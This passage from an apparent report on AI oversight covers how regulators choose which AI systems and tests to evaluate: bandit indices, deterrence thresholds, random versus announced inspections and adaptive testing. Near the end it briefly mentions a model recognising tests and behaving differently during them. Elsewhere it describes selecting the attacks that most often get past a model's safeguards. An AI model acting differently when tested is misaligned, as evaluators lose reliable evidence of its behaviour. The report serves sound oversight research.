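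The index includes the value of learning, so two targets with the same immediate risk can have different priorities. For example, suppose the target from the worked case is at a belief of 0.20, and a second target has the same belief and violation rate but switches between states twice as fast. Full monitoring of either would stop 0.4 violations a year. But for a body that gives all years equal weight, the index is about 0.71 for the slower target and 0.51 for the faster one, because discovering a high-risk period is worth more when the period will last longer. The body should therefore go to the slower target first, although its belief about the faster one will rise sooner after a clean result.

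In the model, a target that has looked safe regains priority while it goes unevaluated, because the body's belief about it drifts back towards the long-run average. A detection moves a target up the list immediately. This ranking avoids much of the permanent neglect that a myopic ranking causes, but the body will still never evaluate a target whose index stays below the others even at its long-run belief.

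The Whittle index is not always optimal. Whittle conjectured that it would be nearly optimal when there are many targets and the body can evaluate a fixed share of them, and later researchers proved this under certain conditions. The running example has a fixed share of one in ten, but the proofs apply as the numbers grow without limit. The body would have to run simulations to check whether 200 systems and 20 evaluations are enough for the index to be nearly optimal.

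In *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits*, Meshram, Manjunath and Gopalan (2016) study a version that is closer to AI evaluation in one respect, which is that choosing a target never reveals its state. It gives only a yes-or-no signal, with "yes" more likely in one state than the other. They calculate the index for cases in which the best rule for a single target is a simple cutoff.

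All these methods assume that targets change independently, which is doubtful for AI. Developers copy each other's methods, and abilities that appear in one company's model often appear later in others. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced ones, and the gap later narrowed. A dangerous result for one leading model should therefore raise the priority of testing its competitors, but a separate index for each target would not do this.

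### Which assumptions fit AI badly

The regulator in the model knows how fast risks change, but AI evaluators have had trouble estimating this even in the areas they test most. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections. An oversight body that had set its schedule by the first estimate would have re-evaluated too late.

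In the model, high-risk periods also end by themselves. A developer can reduce the risk from an AI system by adding safeguards, but the ability to attack a network does not usually disappear from one generation to the next. If high-risk periods never ended, the long-run belief that risk is high would be 100% without monitoring, instead of 40%. A clean result could then justify delaying the next evaluation, but not ending evaluations permanently.

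The model assumes that full monitoring catches every violation. If it caught only half of them in the worked case, a long clean record would lower the belief no further than about 0.15, instead of 0.086.

In the model, changes come at random, but developers know in advance when many changes in AI will come. The oversight body could therefore require developers to announce new versions, new tools and major new uses, and re-evaluate when one of these seems likely to matter, instead of relying on a fixed interval. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its release. The body would still need some checks at other times, because developers may not announce every change and users can find new uses without telling anyone.

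Finally, the model includes only the cost of running the monitoring, but AI evaluators also have to replace their tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, and once two models solve a range in every completed run, it can't show whether a later model is more capable. It can still show whether other developers' models have reached the same level, and AISI expects to test some of those models.

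## How companies respond to the way targets are chosen

A developer that knows how an oversight body picks its targets can consider this when deciding whether to follow a rule. If the body in the running example evaluates only flagged systems, the developers of the other 160 have no reason to fear an evaluation. Economists call this an inspection game, in which the company's best choice depends on how likely the inspector is to come, and the inspector's best choice depends on how likely the company is to break the rules.

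### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a company gains *b* by breaking a rule and pays a penalty *γ* if an evaluation reveals the violation. If its chance of an evaluation is *y*, the violation earns it *b* − *yγ* on average. A company that cares only about this average, and complies when the two choices are equally profitable, will follow the rule if

*y* ≥ *b*/*γ*.

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. For a gain of €2 million, it is 8% if the penalty is €25 million and 20% if the penalty is €10 million. These figures hold only if an evaluation always reveals a violation. If an evaluation revealed a violation only half the time, both thresholds would double.

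To add deterrence to the running example, suppose that the example's violation rates apply to developers that expect no evaluation, and that every violation is deliberate. Without evaluations, an average of 24.4 of the 200 systems would be in violation: 12 flagged, 6 ordinary and 6.4 of the new type. The table shows how many developers would still choose to violate under three ways of using the 20 evaluations.

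| Where the 20 evaluations go | Chance of an evaluation | Average violations, threshold 8% | Average violations, threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all 200 | 10% for every system | 0 | 24.4 |
| Flagged systems only | 50% for 40 systems, none for 160 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Random draw from an announced list of 100 | 20% for 100 systems, none for 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the threshold is 8%, a random draw deters every company. Sixteen evaluations would be enough to do this, so the body could use the other four however it liked. Evaluating only flagged systems gives each of them a far higher chance of evaluation than deterrence requires, but it doesn't deter the companies behind the other 160.

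If the threshold is 20%, a random draw from all 200 systems deters nobody. The body does better if it announces a list of 100 systems and draws its 20 targets from that list. In the table, the list is assumed to contain every flagged system, every system of the new type and 20 ordinary ones, so violations remain only among the other 100 ordinary systems.

These figures overstate the effect of deterrence, because many violations are accidental. A developer that doesn't know about a dangerous flaw in its model can't decide to remove it, but the prospect of an evaluation gives it a reason to look. Deterrence can also be weak in practice. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of it in OSHA's workplace inspections.

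### When to announce the targets

Traffic police have long faced the choice between a secret draw and an announced list. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues for keeping police locations secret when police are abundant or when the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, because drivers will then obey the law everywhere. When police are scarce and fines are low, a secret patrol spread over every road deters nobody, so police should tell drivers where they are.

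*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) illustrates this with a town of 100 people. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, all 50 crime-prone people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, only the other 25 crime-prone people commit crimes.

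Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police facing people they can't tell apart never need more than two levels of monitoring. Suppose all 200 developers in the running example are tempted to break a rule. Half are deterred by an 8% chance of evaluation and half only by a 20% chance, and the body doesn't know which is which. A random draw from all 200 deters 100 developers, and so does a random draw from an announced list of 100. The best plan gives about 33 developers a 20% chance of evaluation and the other 167 an 8% chance. This takes 6.7 + 13.3 = 20 evaluations and deters about 117 developers.

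Monitoring some companies more than others does not always deter more violations than monitoring them all equally. If *F* is the distribution of gains from breaking the rule, the share of companies that violate it is 1 − *F*(*yγ*), where *y* is the level of monitoring and *yγ* is the expected penalty. If this curve flattens steadily as *y* rises, the first few evaluations deter the most, and the body should treat all companies alike. Announcing a list of companies that will be monitored more closely helps when a little monitoring deters almost no one but somewhat more deters many.

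The method also requires that targets know they are on the list and can't easily leave it. People can't change the colour of their eyes, but a developer might rename a product or sell it for a different use. The body could prevent this by listing developers instead of products.

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announce some speed checks in advance, publishing the stretch of motorway and the six-hour period in which they will use a hidden camera. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that a driver on an announced stretch had roughly a 25% chance of passing a working camera, compared with 1–2% on one major motorway on days without announcements. In their data for 2002, 3.2% of vehicles that passed a camera during announced checks received a ticket, compared with 4.2% during unannounced ones. In the first half of 2003, the rate was higher during announced checks (1.8%, compared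 with 1.2%). These raw figures don't adjust for differences between roads and times. Using their full model, they concluded that the benefit of extra enforcement, in lives saved, was close to its cost.

Announcing checks can also help the body measure how much an evaluation deters violations. The body would compare the violation rates of listed and unlisted systems, then divide the difference by the difference in their chances of being evaluated. To do this, it would have to evaluate a few unlisted systems. The comparison would be fair only if the body had chosen the list without regard to risk, so the best list for measuring deterrence is not the one that prevents the most violations.

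### Making the threat credible

The threat of evaluation deters companies only if they believe the body will carry it out. Companies can foresee that if they all comply, evaluations will find no violations, and a body that wants to find them will be tempted to use its staff elsewhere.

In the second half of their paper, Che and colleagues let companies choose whether to break the rules and assume the regulator can't commit to a monitoring policy in advance. Suppose first that the regulator ignores past data. Companies then violate just often enough to make monitoring worth its cost, and the regulator monitors just often enough to keep them at the threshold between complying and violating. In the worked case from the previous section, companies would commit 0.8 violations a year if they took every opportunity, and a year of full monitoring costs as much as 0.6 violations. Companies therefore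 take 0.6/0.8 = 75% of their opportunities.

The penalty doesn't appear in this calculation. If lawmakers doubled it, the threshold would halve, the regulator would monitor half as much, and companies would still take 75% of their opportunities. Higher penalties don't reduce violations under a myopic regulator either.

A regulator that values learning does better, because it monitors more than it would if it cared only about the violations it expects to stop, and companies know this. If companies in the worked case took every opportunity, the myopic regulator would catch just under half of the violations, while the regulator with the lower cutoff of 0.20 would catch nearly 80%. Suppose the deterrence threshold is 60%. Companies will take every opportunity under the myopic regulator, but under the other they will cut back until violations are rare enough that its monitoring drops to 60%. The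 second regulator's wish to learn makes its threat credible without any promise, and under such a regulator higher penalties do reduce violations.

An oversight body that can bind itself doesn't need this help. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that commits in advance to its chances of auditing different claims, such as applications for benefits or credit. They prove that, with this commitment, higher penalties and cheaper audits never make the agency worse off. Under certain assumptions, including that no single claimant affects the overall pattern of claims, the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audits to the claims it receives instead of following a fixed rule. For AI, a law could require the body to do at least 16 evaluations a year on targets chosen by public lottery, which would be enough for the 8% threshold in the running example.

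### What to publish

The deterrent value of learning disappears if companies see the same data as the regulator. Che and colleagues show that companies then adjust their behaviour to the regulator's current belief. In the worked case, they take 30% of their opportunities just after a detection, when the regulator is certain that the risk is high. They take 75% when its estimate of the probability of high risk has fallen to 0.40, and all of them when it reaches 0.30. At every estimate from 0.30 up, the expected harm without monitoring equals the cost of monitoring, so the regulator's loss is the same whether it ignores the data, uses it myopically or also values what it would learn from monitoring.

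This conflicts with good reasons for openness. Companies want to know why the body chose them, lawmakers want to know whether it chooses fairly, and Cotra's argument for publishing evidence about AI risk applies to a regulator's findings too. But a developer that has both the selection rule and the latest results can work out its own risk score.

It would be a mistake to keep secret whether evaluations are taking place at all. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* models a company that is unsure whether its inspector has the capacity to carry out audits. Each period without an audit makes weak capacity seem more likely. After enough such periods, the company breaks the rules, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

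Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that the oversight body is weak and has only a 5% chance of evaluating it each year, and a 70% chance that the body is capable and has a 30% chance of doing so. The company then puts the chance of an evaluation in the first year at 22.5%. If it complies only when this estimate is at least 20%, it complies at first. After one year without an evaluation, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 20.8%, and after two years to 19.0%, so the company starts to violate the rules. An evaluation in the third year would raise the estimate to about 27%, even if the evaluators found nothing wrong.

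The company in this example looks only one year ahead, but the company in the model also fears losing future profits, since detection ends its business with the inspector. It may therefore violate only after a much longer silence. The model implies that steady capacity is valuable. If two bodies have the same average audit rate, the one with a higher minimum and a lower peak keeps the company's estimate higher during a long silence.

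The two models concern different information, so an oversight body can follow both. It could promptly publish how many evaluations it has completed, including those that found nothing, along with the minimum chance of selection and the penalties. It could withhold risk scores and detailed findings until companies could no longer use them to predict its next targets, and let a court or parliamentary auditor check them in the meantime. If users were in danger, the body should warn them at once, even if companies might learn something from the warning.

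*Timing of Inspections Predictable* finds that regular inspections are best when a company's work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly delays breakdowns. Most safeguards on AI systems exist to prevent failures, which favours random timing.

### How Chilean fish sellers adapted

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a field experiment in Chile that tested predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. The researchers worked with the national fisheries service on the 2015 ban, studying 106 groups of vendors who move together between street markets. They chose at random which groups inspectors would visit, whether the visits followed a fixed schedule, and whether they took place once or twice a week. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a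 $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To find out what vendors did when no inspector was present, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no intervention. Visits on a fixed schedule reduced it by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

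The effect of visit frequency is less certain. Weekly visits reduced the share by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' habits faster. But even if frequency made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 28 times in 100. The experiment gives no evidence that doubling the visits helped, but it doesn't show that fewer visits are better.

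Some vendors avoided fines by hiding the hake in a cooler and selling it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, before the ban, because inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks. Inspections alone reduced sales of openly displayed fresh hake by 18 points. When the researchers included hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An agency that relied on its inspectors' reports would have overestimated its success.

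Vendors also sold more hake in the markets that inspectors did not visit. The inspectors chose which markets to skip, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised ones. A campaign that told shoppers about the ban reduced sales about as much as inspections did, and vendors did not respond to it by hiding fish. The government later expanded the campaign.

AI companies could adapt in similar ways. If evaluators are more lenient with products labelled as research prototypes, more products will carry that label. A company that knows which month the evaluators come could postpone a risky internal experiment until they have left. Surprise visits are harder to arrange at an AI company than at a fish market, because evaluators may need weeks to set up access to a model. Evaluators who want to surprise developers would need access they can use at any time.

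In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, unpredictable visits are the most effective in the long run if inspectors are plentiful, but concentrating on one market is better if inspectors are few. Their experiment therefore does not refute the case for announced targets.

### Repeat offenders and companies with several systems

A regulator can lower the deterrence threshold without raising fines if each violation leads to closer scrutiny later. If a company faces a €10 million fine and €15 million in costs from later scrutiny, its total penalty is €25 million, and the threshold for a gain of €2 million falls from 20% to 8%. A random draw from all 200 systems then deters every company.

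The US Environmental Protection Agency escalates enforcement against the worst and most persistent air polluters. It designates them high priority violators, which brings more inspections and larger fines until they have fixed every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The refinery received double the usual fine for a minor release in 2012. It left the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

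Blundell and colleagues fitted a model of plants' decisions to seven years of records covering most heavily polluting industrial plants in the United States. They estimate that without escalation, pollution would cause 164% more damage for the same total fines, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage constant. These are simulations, but they suggest that the later consequences a company expects from a violation can matter more than the immediate fine.

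The Texas environmental regulator also links plants with the same owner. Each plant has one score based on its own violations and another based on those of all its owner's plants, and a poor score on either makes an inspection more likely. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) covers 7,379 Texas plants, from petrol stations to factories, that were subject to hazardous-waste or water-pollution rules between 2012 and 2020. Violations at one plant were correlated with violations at the same owner's other plants.

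They then simulated a larger inspection budget, which raised each plant's yearly chance of an inspection by 10 percentage points on average. Among companies with several plants, directing the extra inspections by each plant's own record reduced the social cost of pollution by 55% compared with untargeted inspections. Directing them by the owner's record reduced it by 76%. ("Social cost" here reflects the regulator's own priorities, but the results were similar with more direct measures of pollution.)

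Leisten and Vreugdenhil attribute about 9 of the 76 points to better targeting, since an inspection of one plant provides information about the owner's others. They attribute the rest to incentives, because an owner takes more care at every plant when a violation at one brings inspectors to all of them.

In the running example, suppose that 40 developers have five systems each and use the same safeguards in all five. A developer gains €2 million per system, or €10 million in total, by using inadequate safeguards, and the fine is €10 million per violation found. A random draw of 20 systems includes an average of 0.5 systems per developer, so a developer that violates expects to pay €5 million in fines, which is less than it gains, and it will violate. If a violation in one system leads the body to evaluate the developer's other four, the developer has a 41% chance of having at least one system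 drawn and being fined for all five. The expected fine is then about €21 million, so the developer complies.

The body must have evaluators available to carry out this threat. If only one developer violates, the follow-up takes four evaluations. If all 40 do, the first draw will catch about 16 or 17 of them, and the follow-up will take more than 60 evaluations, or three years' work. A developer that expects most others to comply therefore has good reason to comply too, but one that expects widespread violations could reasonably bet that the body won't reach its other systems.

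### Monitoring that finds more than evaluators can handle

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, use a mathematical model to explain why a modest investment in automated monitoring may not solve the shortage of evaluators. In the model, a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a company that it catches can either stop the harmful conduct or pay to redesign it. The redesigned version is a new violation that the regulator has to detect.

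If penalties are limited, the game between the company and the regulator has three possible outcomes: the company complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator recognises the violation and then stops, or it redesigns again and again. Better AI monitoring can move the company from repeated redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator invests enough to cross a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator detects more violations and has more work, but total harm may not fall. If the company also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to reach the threshold.

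The problem is worse when people have to check what the software flags. Suppose a tool scans all 200 systems in the running example, 20 of which are in violation. It flags 18 of those 20 and 20% of the 180 compliant systems, for a total of 54. Only a third of the flags are correct, so 20 evaluations will confirm six or seven violations. If the tool flagged all 20 violating systems, the evaluators would confirm about seven. If it still flagged 18 but wrongly flagged only 5% of the compliant systems, they would confirm about 13. Reducing false alarms is therefore much more useful here than detecting the last two violations.

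Many AI systems take little effort to redesign. A developer could respond to a finding about one dangerous prompt by blocking that prompt and leaving similar ones open. A regulator that closed the case each time would record a growing number of successful interventions while the system remained dangerous. The regulator would do better to require a fix for the whole class of failures and treat a close variant as a repeat offence.

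### A few large developers

A body such as the AI Office might evaluate each of the few leading developers every year or two, so neither choosing companies at random nor announcing a list would add much deterrence. Developers would still be unsure when evaluators would come and what they would test. The lesson from Chile therefore applies more to the timing and content of evaluations than to the choice of company.

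Escalation and linked inspection carry over well to AI because a large developer's systems share staff and safeguards, and the developer can't easily escape its record by setting up under another name. But if a unit can examine only four or five models a year, following up on all of one developer's models could take most of its capacity. The unit would have to keep some evaluators in reserve or be able to bring in outside experts quickly.

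Che and colleagues' argument that a wish to learn makes monitoring credible applies poorly to leading AI developers. In their model, opportunities to break the rules go to many small companies, none of which considers how its own behaviour will affect later monitoring. A leading AI developer would consider this, and it knows its own results, which make up much of the regulator's data. It could behave well for a year in the hope that evaluators would turn to its competitors. With so few companies, a minimum number of evaluations fixed in law deters violations more reliably than the regulator's wish to learn.

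Some violations may also be too profitable for any number of evaluations to deter. If releasing a model before a rival is worth €200 million to a developer and the penalty for skipping a required safety test is €150 million, the threshold is 133%, and the developer will skip the test even if it is certain to be caught. The regulator would need either a larger penalty or the power to keep the model off the market until the developer has done the test, which would remove the gain from skipping it.

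## Choosing which tests to run on a single AI system

Once evaluators have access to a system, they face the same choice on a smaller scale. They can run only a limited number of tests, especially if an expert has to judge each result. They can find the most failures by testing the uses where they expect the system to fail, or learn how often it fails in practice by testing across all its ordinary uses.

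### Two different failure rates

Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions, and 5% of them are about doses for children. It gets 20% of those dangerously wrong, compared with 0.5% of all other questions. Users therefore receive a dangerous answer 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.5% of the time. The table shows three ways of using 200 tests.

| Tests on children's doses | Tests on other questions | Average number of failures found | Share of tests failed | Typical error of the corrected estimate |
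|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (random draw from all use) | 190 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 80 | 120 | 17 | 8% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 160 | 40 | 32 | 16% | 1.1 percentage points |

An evaluator who ran 160 of 200 tests on children's doses and reported a failure rate of 16% would overstate the rate users encounter by a factor of about eleven. To correct this, the evaluator can multiply each group's failure rate by that group's share of use and add the results, which is the same idea as Horvitz-Thompson weighting. With 80 tests on doses, the evaluator finds more than five times as many failures as with a random draw, and the corrected estimate is also slightly more accurate. With 160, only 40 tests remain for the other 95% of the chatbot's use, and the estimate becomes less accurate.

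The higher rate can still be relevant for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon will also look for the requests that get past the safeguards.

Searching improves the estimate most when nearly all failures occur in a small part of the system's use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in three small language models that answered school maths problems. The problems came from templates, each with about 100,000 variations in names and numbers. On one template, about 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7.

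Kim and colleagues' method starts by drawing variations at random. It then raises the probability of drawing the values that appeared in failures, and repeats this several times. It weights each failure by its original probability divided by its new one to correct for the changed probabilities. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for the same precision. But they left out cases where they had seen too few failures for a reliable estimate, and an evaluator looking for very rare dangers would often see too few as well.

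### Searching without raising false alarms

An evaluator who searches for failures usually decides what to test next, and when to stop, by looking at the results so far. This invalidates ordinary significance tests. Suppose an evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, which means judging a sound system unsound. If the evaluator checks the results ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as they look significant, that chance rises to about 19%, because each check could produce a false alarm. An evaluator who never stopped checking would be certain to raise one eventually.

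*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the evaluation as a series of bets. The evaluator first defines a failing group, for example any kind of use that makes up at least 5% of the total and has a success rate below 85%. The evaluator then starts with an imaginary stake of 1, picks a group they suspect is failing, draws a test from it at random, and bets that the system will fail.

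Suppose the evaluator suspects that the system succeeds only 60% of the time in the chosen group. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and a success multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the true success rate is 85%, the average multiplier is

0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1,

so the evaluator gains nothing on average. If the true rate is higher, the evaluator loses on average. A player who starts with 1 in a game with no expected gain has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore declare a failure when the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results or switches to another group. Five failures in the first ten tests would be enough. If the evaluator's suspicion is correct, it takes roughly 16 tests.

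The version that worked best also updates the suspected success rate after each result. It splits the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so that losses while the evaluator is still learning where to look don't use up the whole stake.

To pass a system, the evaluator makes a second bet, that the system does well in the groups the evaluator currently suspects most. This bet begins only after a set number of tests (40 in the main experiments). A pass means that this evaluator's search method did not find a failing group. It rules out failing groups only if the search would eventually find any that exist, and even then only as the number of tests grows very large.

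In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. An automated evaluator that learned from each result detected the weakness more often than one that spread its tests evenly across subjects and levels. The second evaluator often passed the flawed system. An evaluator that knew the weakness in advance needed only 15–25 tests.

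They then applied the method to a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The required rate was 83%, so the system would have passed on its average even though 11 categories fell short. The learning evaluator concentrated on the weak categories and needed fewer tests than every other method except one that was given information in advance about where to test.

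The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a poor evaluator may still find nothing. It holds only if each test is a fair draw from its group. If evaluators write the questions themselves, or have a language model write them, they may find a real weakness in a group that makes up much less than 5% of use. That weakness would still be worth reporting, but it would not show that the system fails the standard they set.

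### Filling the gaps in operating logs

An evaluator assessing a new version of an AI agent may have the company's logs from an older one. Using these logs requires no new runs, but the new version may get into situations that the old one rarely encountered. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) fills these gaps in the logs with a few extra runs, called probes, to estimate the new agent's average score.

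The method needs the logs, the probability that the new agent takes each possible action in each situation, and a budget of probes. From the logs, it estimates how the environment responds to each action, and uses this to predict how often the new agent will be in each situation and what it will do there. It then chooses probes to minimise the mismatch

Σ *d*²/*q*,

where *d* is the share of the new agent's time spent on a particular action in a particular situation, and *q* is the share of the combined logs and probes. The sum is 1 if the two match perfectly. It becomes very large if the agent often does something that the data hardly cover.

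For example, suppose the new agent will spend 20% of its time in heavy traffic, but 100 logged runs of equal length spent only 2% of their time there. The mismatch is 2.65. Nine probes spent entirely in heavy traffic would reduce it to 1.11, while nine ordinary runs of the new agent would reduce it only to 1.81. In practice, a car has to drive to the traffic first, so the calculation includes only probes that the environment allows.

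The evaluator runs the probes in three rounds, updating the predictions after each, and then weights every recorded score by *d*/*q*. Li, Bi and Ding prove that, for a fixed plan and sufficiently accurate estimates, the mean squared error is at most a constant times the mismatch divided by the number of runs. Their bound for the three-round version has extra terms for errors in the predictions.

In a simulated maze with 100 logged runs, the mean squared error was 8.8 using the logs alone. Adding five ordinary runs of the new agent cut it to 0.74, while adding five designed probes cut it to 0.085. In a driving simulator that replays real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, 50 probes reduced the typical error by 70% compared with using 1,000 logged runs alone, while 50 ordinary runs reduced it by 39%. The probes' advantage nearly disappeared when 200 were used. With 500 logged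 runs, 100 ordinary runs did slightly better than 100 probes, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

The method suits vehicles and robots better than general-purpose AI agents. The driving study described each situation with 12 features and sorted the situations into 40 clusters, but nobody has a comparable list of the situations an agent can meet on the internet. The evaluator would also need access to the agent's action probabilities and to logs that the company had not selected to look good. An average score can hide a rare catastrophe. Li, Bi and Ding leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work.

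### A fixed number of expert verdicts

Some tests take little effort to run but a lot to judge. In *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, Wu (2026) studies a bandit problem with a hard limit on the number of trusted verdicts. The method is meant for developers choosing among prompts or agent designs, but an evaluator could use it to find which of several attacks most often gets past a model's safeguards.

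In each round, the evaluator picks an attack, tries it on a new request, and sees an easily obtained signal, such as the request's topic. The evaluator then decides whether to pay an expert to judge the result. Expert verdicts help tell the attacks apart only for some topics, and the evaluator doesn't know which.

Before starting, the evaluator lists every set of topics that might be informative and every pattern of success rates the attacks might have. The method divides the expert verdicts among topics so that each possible set gets a reasonable share. It also sets how often to try each attack so that the results distinguish between patterns with different best attacks. After each verdict, it updates the likelihood of every combination of topic set and pattern. When the verdicts run out, the evaluator uses the attack that is best under the most likely combination.

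The method never exceeds the limit, and Wu proves a bound on its expected regret. But the bound requires a lot of expert verdicts by the standards of a small evaluation. Suppose there are four attacks, the best succeeds 75% of the time, no other succeeds more than half the time, and every topic is informative. The formula then requires about 710 expert verdicts to make the expected loss from choosing the wrong attack negligible over 8,192 rounds. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the proof would not guarantee it.

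The experiments are also discouraging for practical use. In simulations where the true combination was on the lists, the method with a proven guarantee had an average regret of 196, compared with 84 for a variant of Thompson sampling without one. An adaptive version with its own guarantee had about 7% less regret than a fixed plan, but its error bound was too loose to rule anything out in any of the 24 settings.

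On JudgeBench, a collection of real verdicts by AI judges, Wu had to estimate the lists from 144 trusted labels. With these estimates, two versions of the method had 12 and 16 times the regret of a simpler form of Thompson sampling that did not select which results to verify. An evaluator with little past data should probably use the simpler method or have experts judge a random sample.

### Shorter benchmarks

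Most research on reducing the number of tests concerns benchmarks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on the subject. Many of the methods adapt the test to the model, as some computerised school exams do for students.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, first fitted a statistical model to the answers of more than 3,000 existing AI models. It gives the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly as

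*c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a weak model gets it right anyway. To test a new model, the program starts with a question of average difficulty and updates its estimate of θ after each answer. It picks the next question at random from the five that would be most informative at that estimate. A question that the model will almost certainly get right is a poor choice because the answer would hardly change the estimate. The program stops when the estimate is precise enough, but not before 30 questions.

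It needed 30–89 questions per benchmark. On one benchmark of 5,600 questions, it used 41 and had an average error of 0.157 on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3.

Much of the saving in such studies comes from asking fewer questions rather than from choosing them well. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adaptive medical test reached its target precision with 58 questions on average out of 2,815, a saving of 98%. With 50 questions, the typical error was 0.40 for adaptive selection and 0.51 for random selection. If the error falls with the square root of the number of questions, as it usually does, about 81 random questions would match 50 adaptive ones and still save 97%. Ling and colleagues also note that random selection can remain competitive when new models differ a lot from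 those used to calibrate the test.

Very short tests can put similar models in the wrong order. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut a collection of questions 770-fold, to 41. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the full collection, so about one in 13 pairs of models changed order. According to Ling and colleagues, no reduction is safe for every benchmark, and telling two close models apart may take nearly all the questions.

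*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that needs no calibration on earlier models. The tool can use any question in the benchmark, and it stops testing when a 97% credible interval for the score (the range that should contain the true value with 97% probability) is narrower than five percentage points. It can also stop with a wider interval if progress stalls. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it removed 57–97% of the planned runs and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

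The largest saving came from stopping after 54 runs, which left at least 146 of the 200 questions unused. Skipping that many questions is acceptable for estimating an average, but it could miss a single dangerous ability. A model that can carry out an attack once in 100 attempts has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The tool therefore requires much more precision before stopping if the success rate appears to be below 1%, although none of the nine trials had a rate that low. Pilditch also found in simulations that intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so evaluators should treat them as somewhat too narrow.

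### When the assumptions fail

To estimate how often a system fails in use, an evaluator has to know how people use it. If questions about children's doses made up 10% of the chatbot's use instead of 5%, the true failure rate would be 2.5% instead of 1.5%. Running more tests would not correct an estimate based on the wrong share. Developers' usage data could help, but they can't show how people will use a product that is not yet on sale. An evaluator could report the failure rate for each kind of use, so that others can recalculate the overall rate when usage changes.

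The methods also assume that the system behaves the same way throughout the tests and afterwards. If the developer updates the model partway through, the evaluator will combine results from two systems. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them also breaks this assumption.

Errors in judging which answers are failures can invalidate the statistical guarantees. Suppose an automated judge catches every dangerous answer from the chatbot but also marks 2% of the safe answers as dangerous. The measured failure rate would be 3.4% instead of 1.5%. An adaptive search could make this worse by concentrating on questions whose answers the judge mislabels. Human experts should therefore recheck a random sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it marked as safe, so that the evaluator can correct the estimate.

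### How much capacity the savings free

Cutting the number of tests by a given percentage shortens the whole evaluation by a smaller percentage, because much of the work comes before and after the tests. Suppose running the tests and judging the answers takes 30% of the staff time in an evaluation, and a better method cuts that part by 80%. The whole evaluation then takes 24% less time, and the body in the running example could do about 26 evaluations a year instead of 20. If running and judging took only 10% of the time, it could do about 22.

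AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, but testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it cost only about $2,000. Halving the number of runs would have saved about $1,000 and almost no staff time. Saving computation matters more for very large sets of tests. Pilditch gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each. Asking every question five times takes a million calls to the model.

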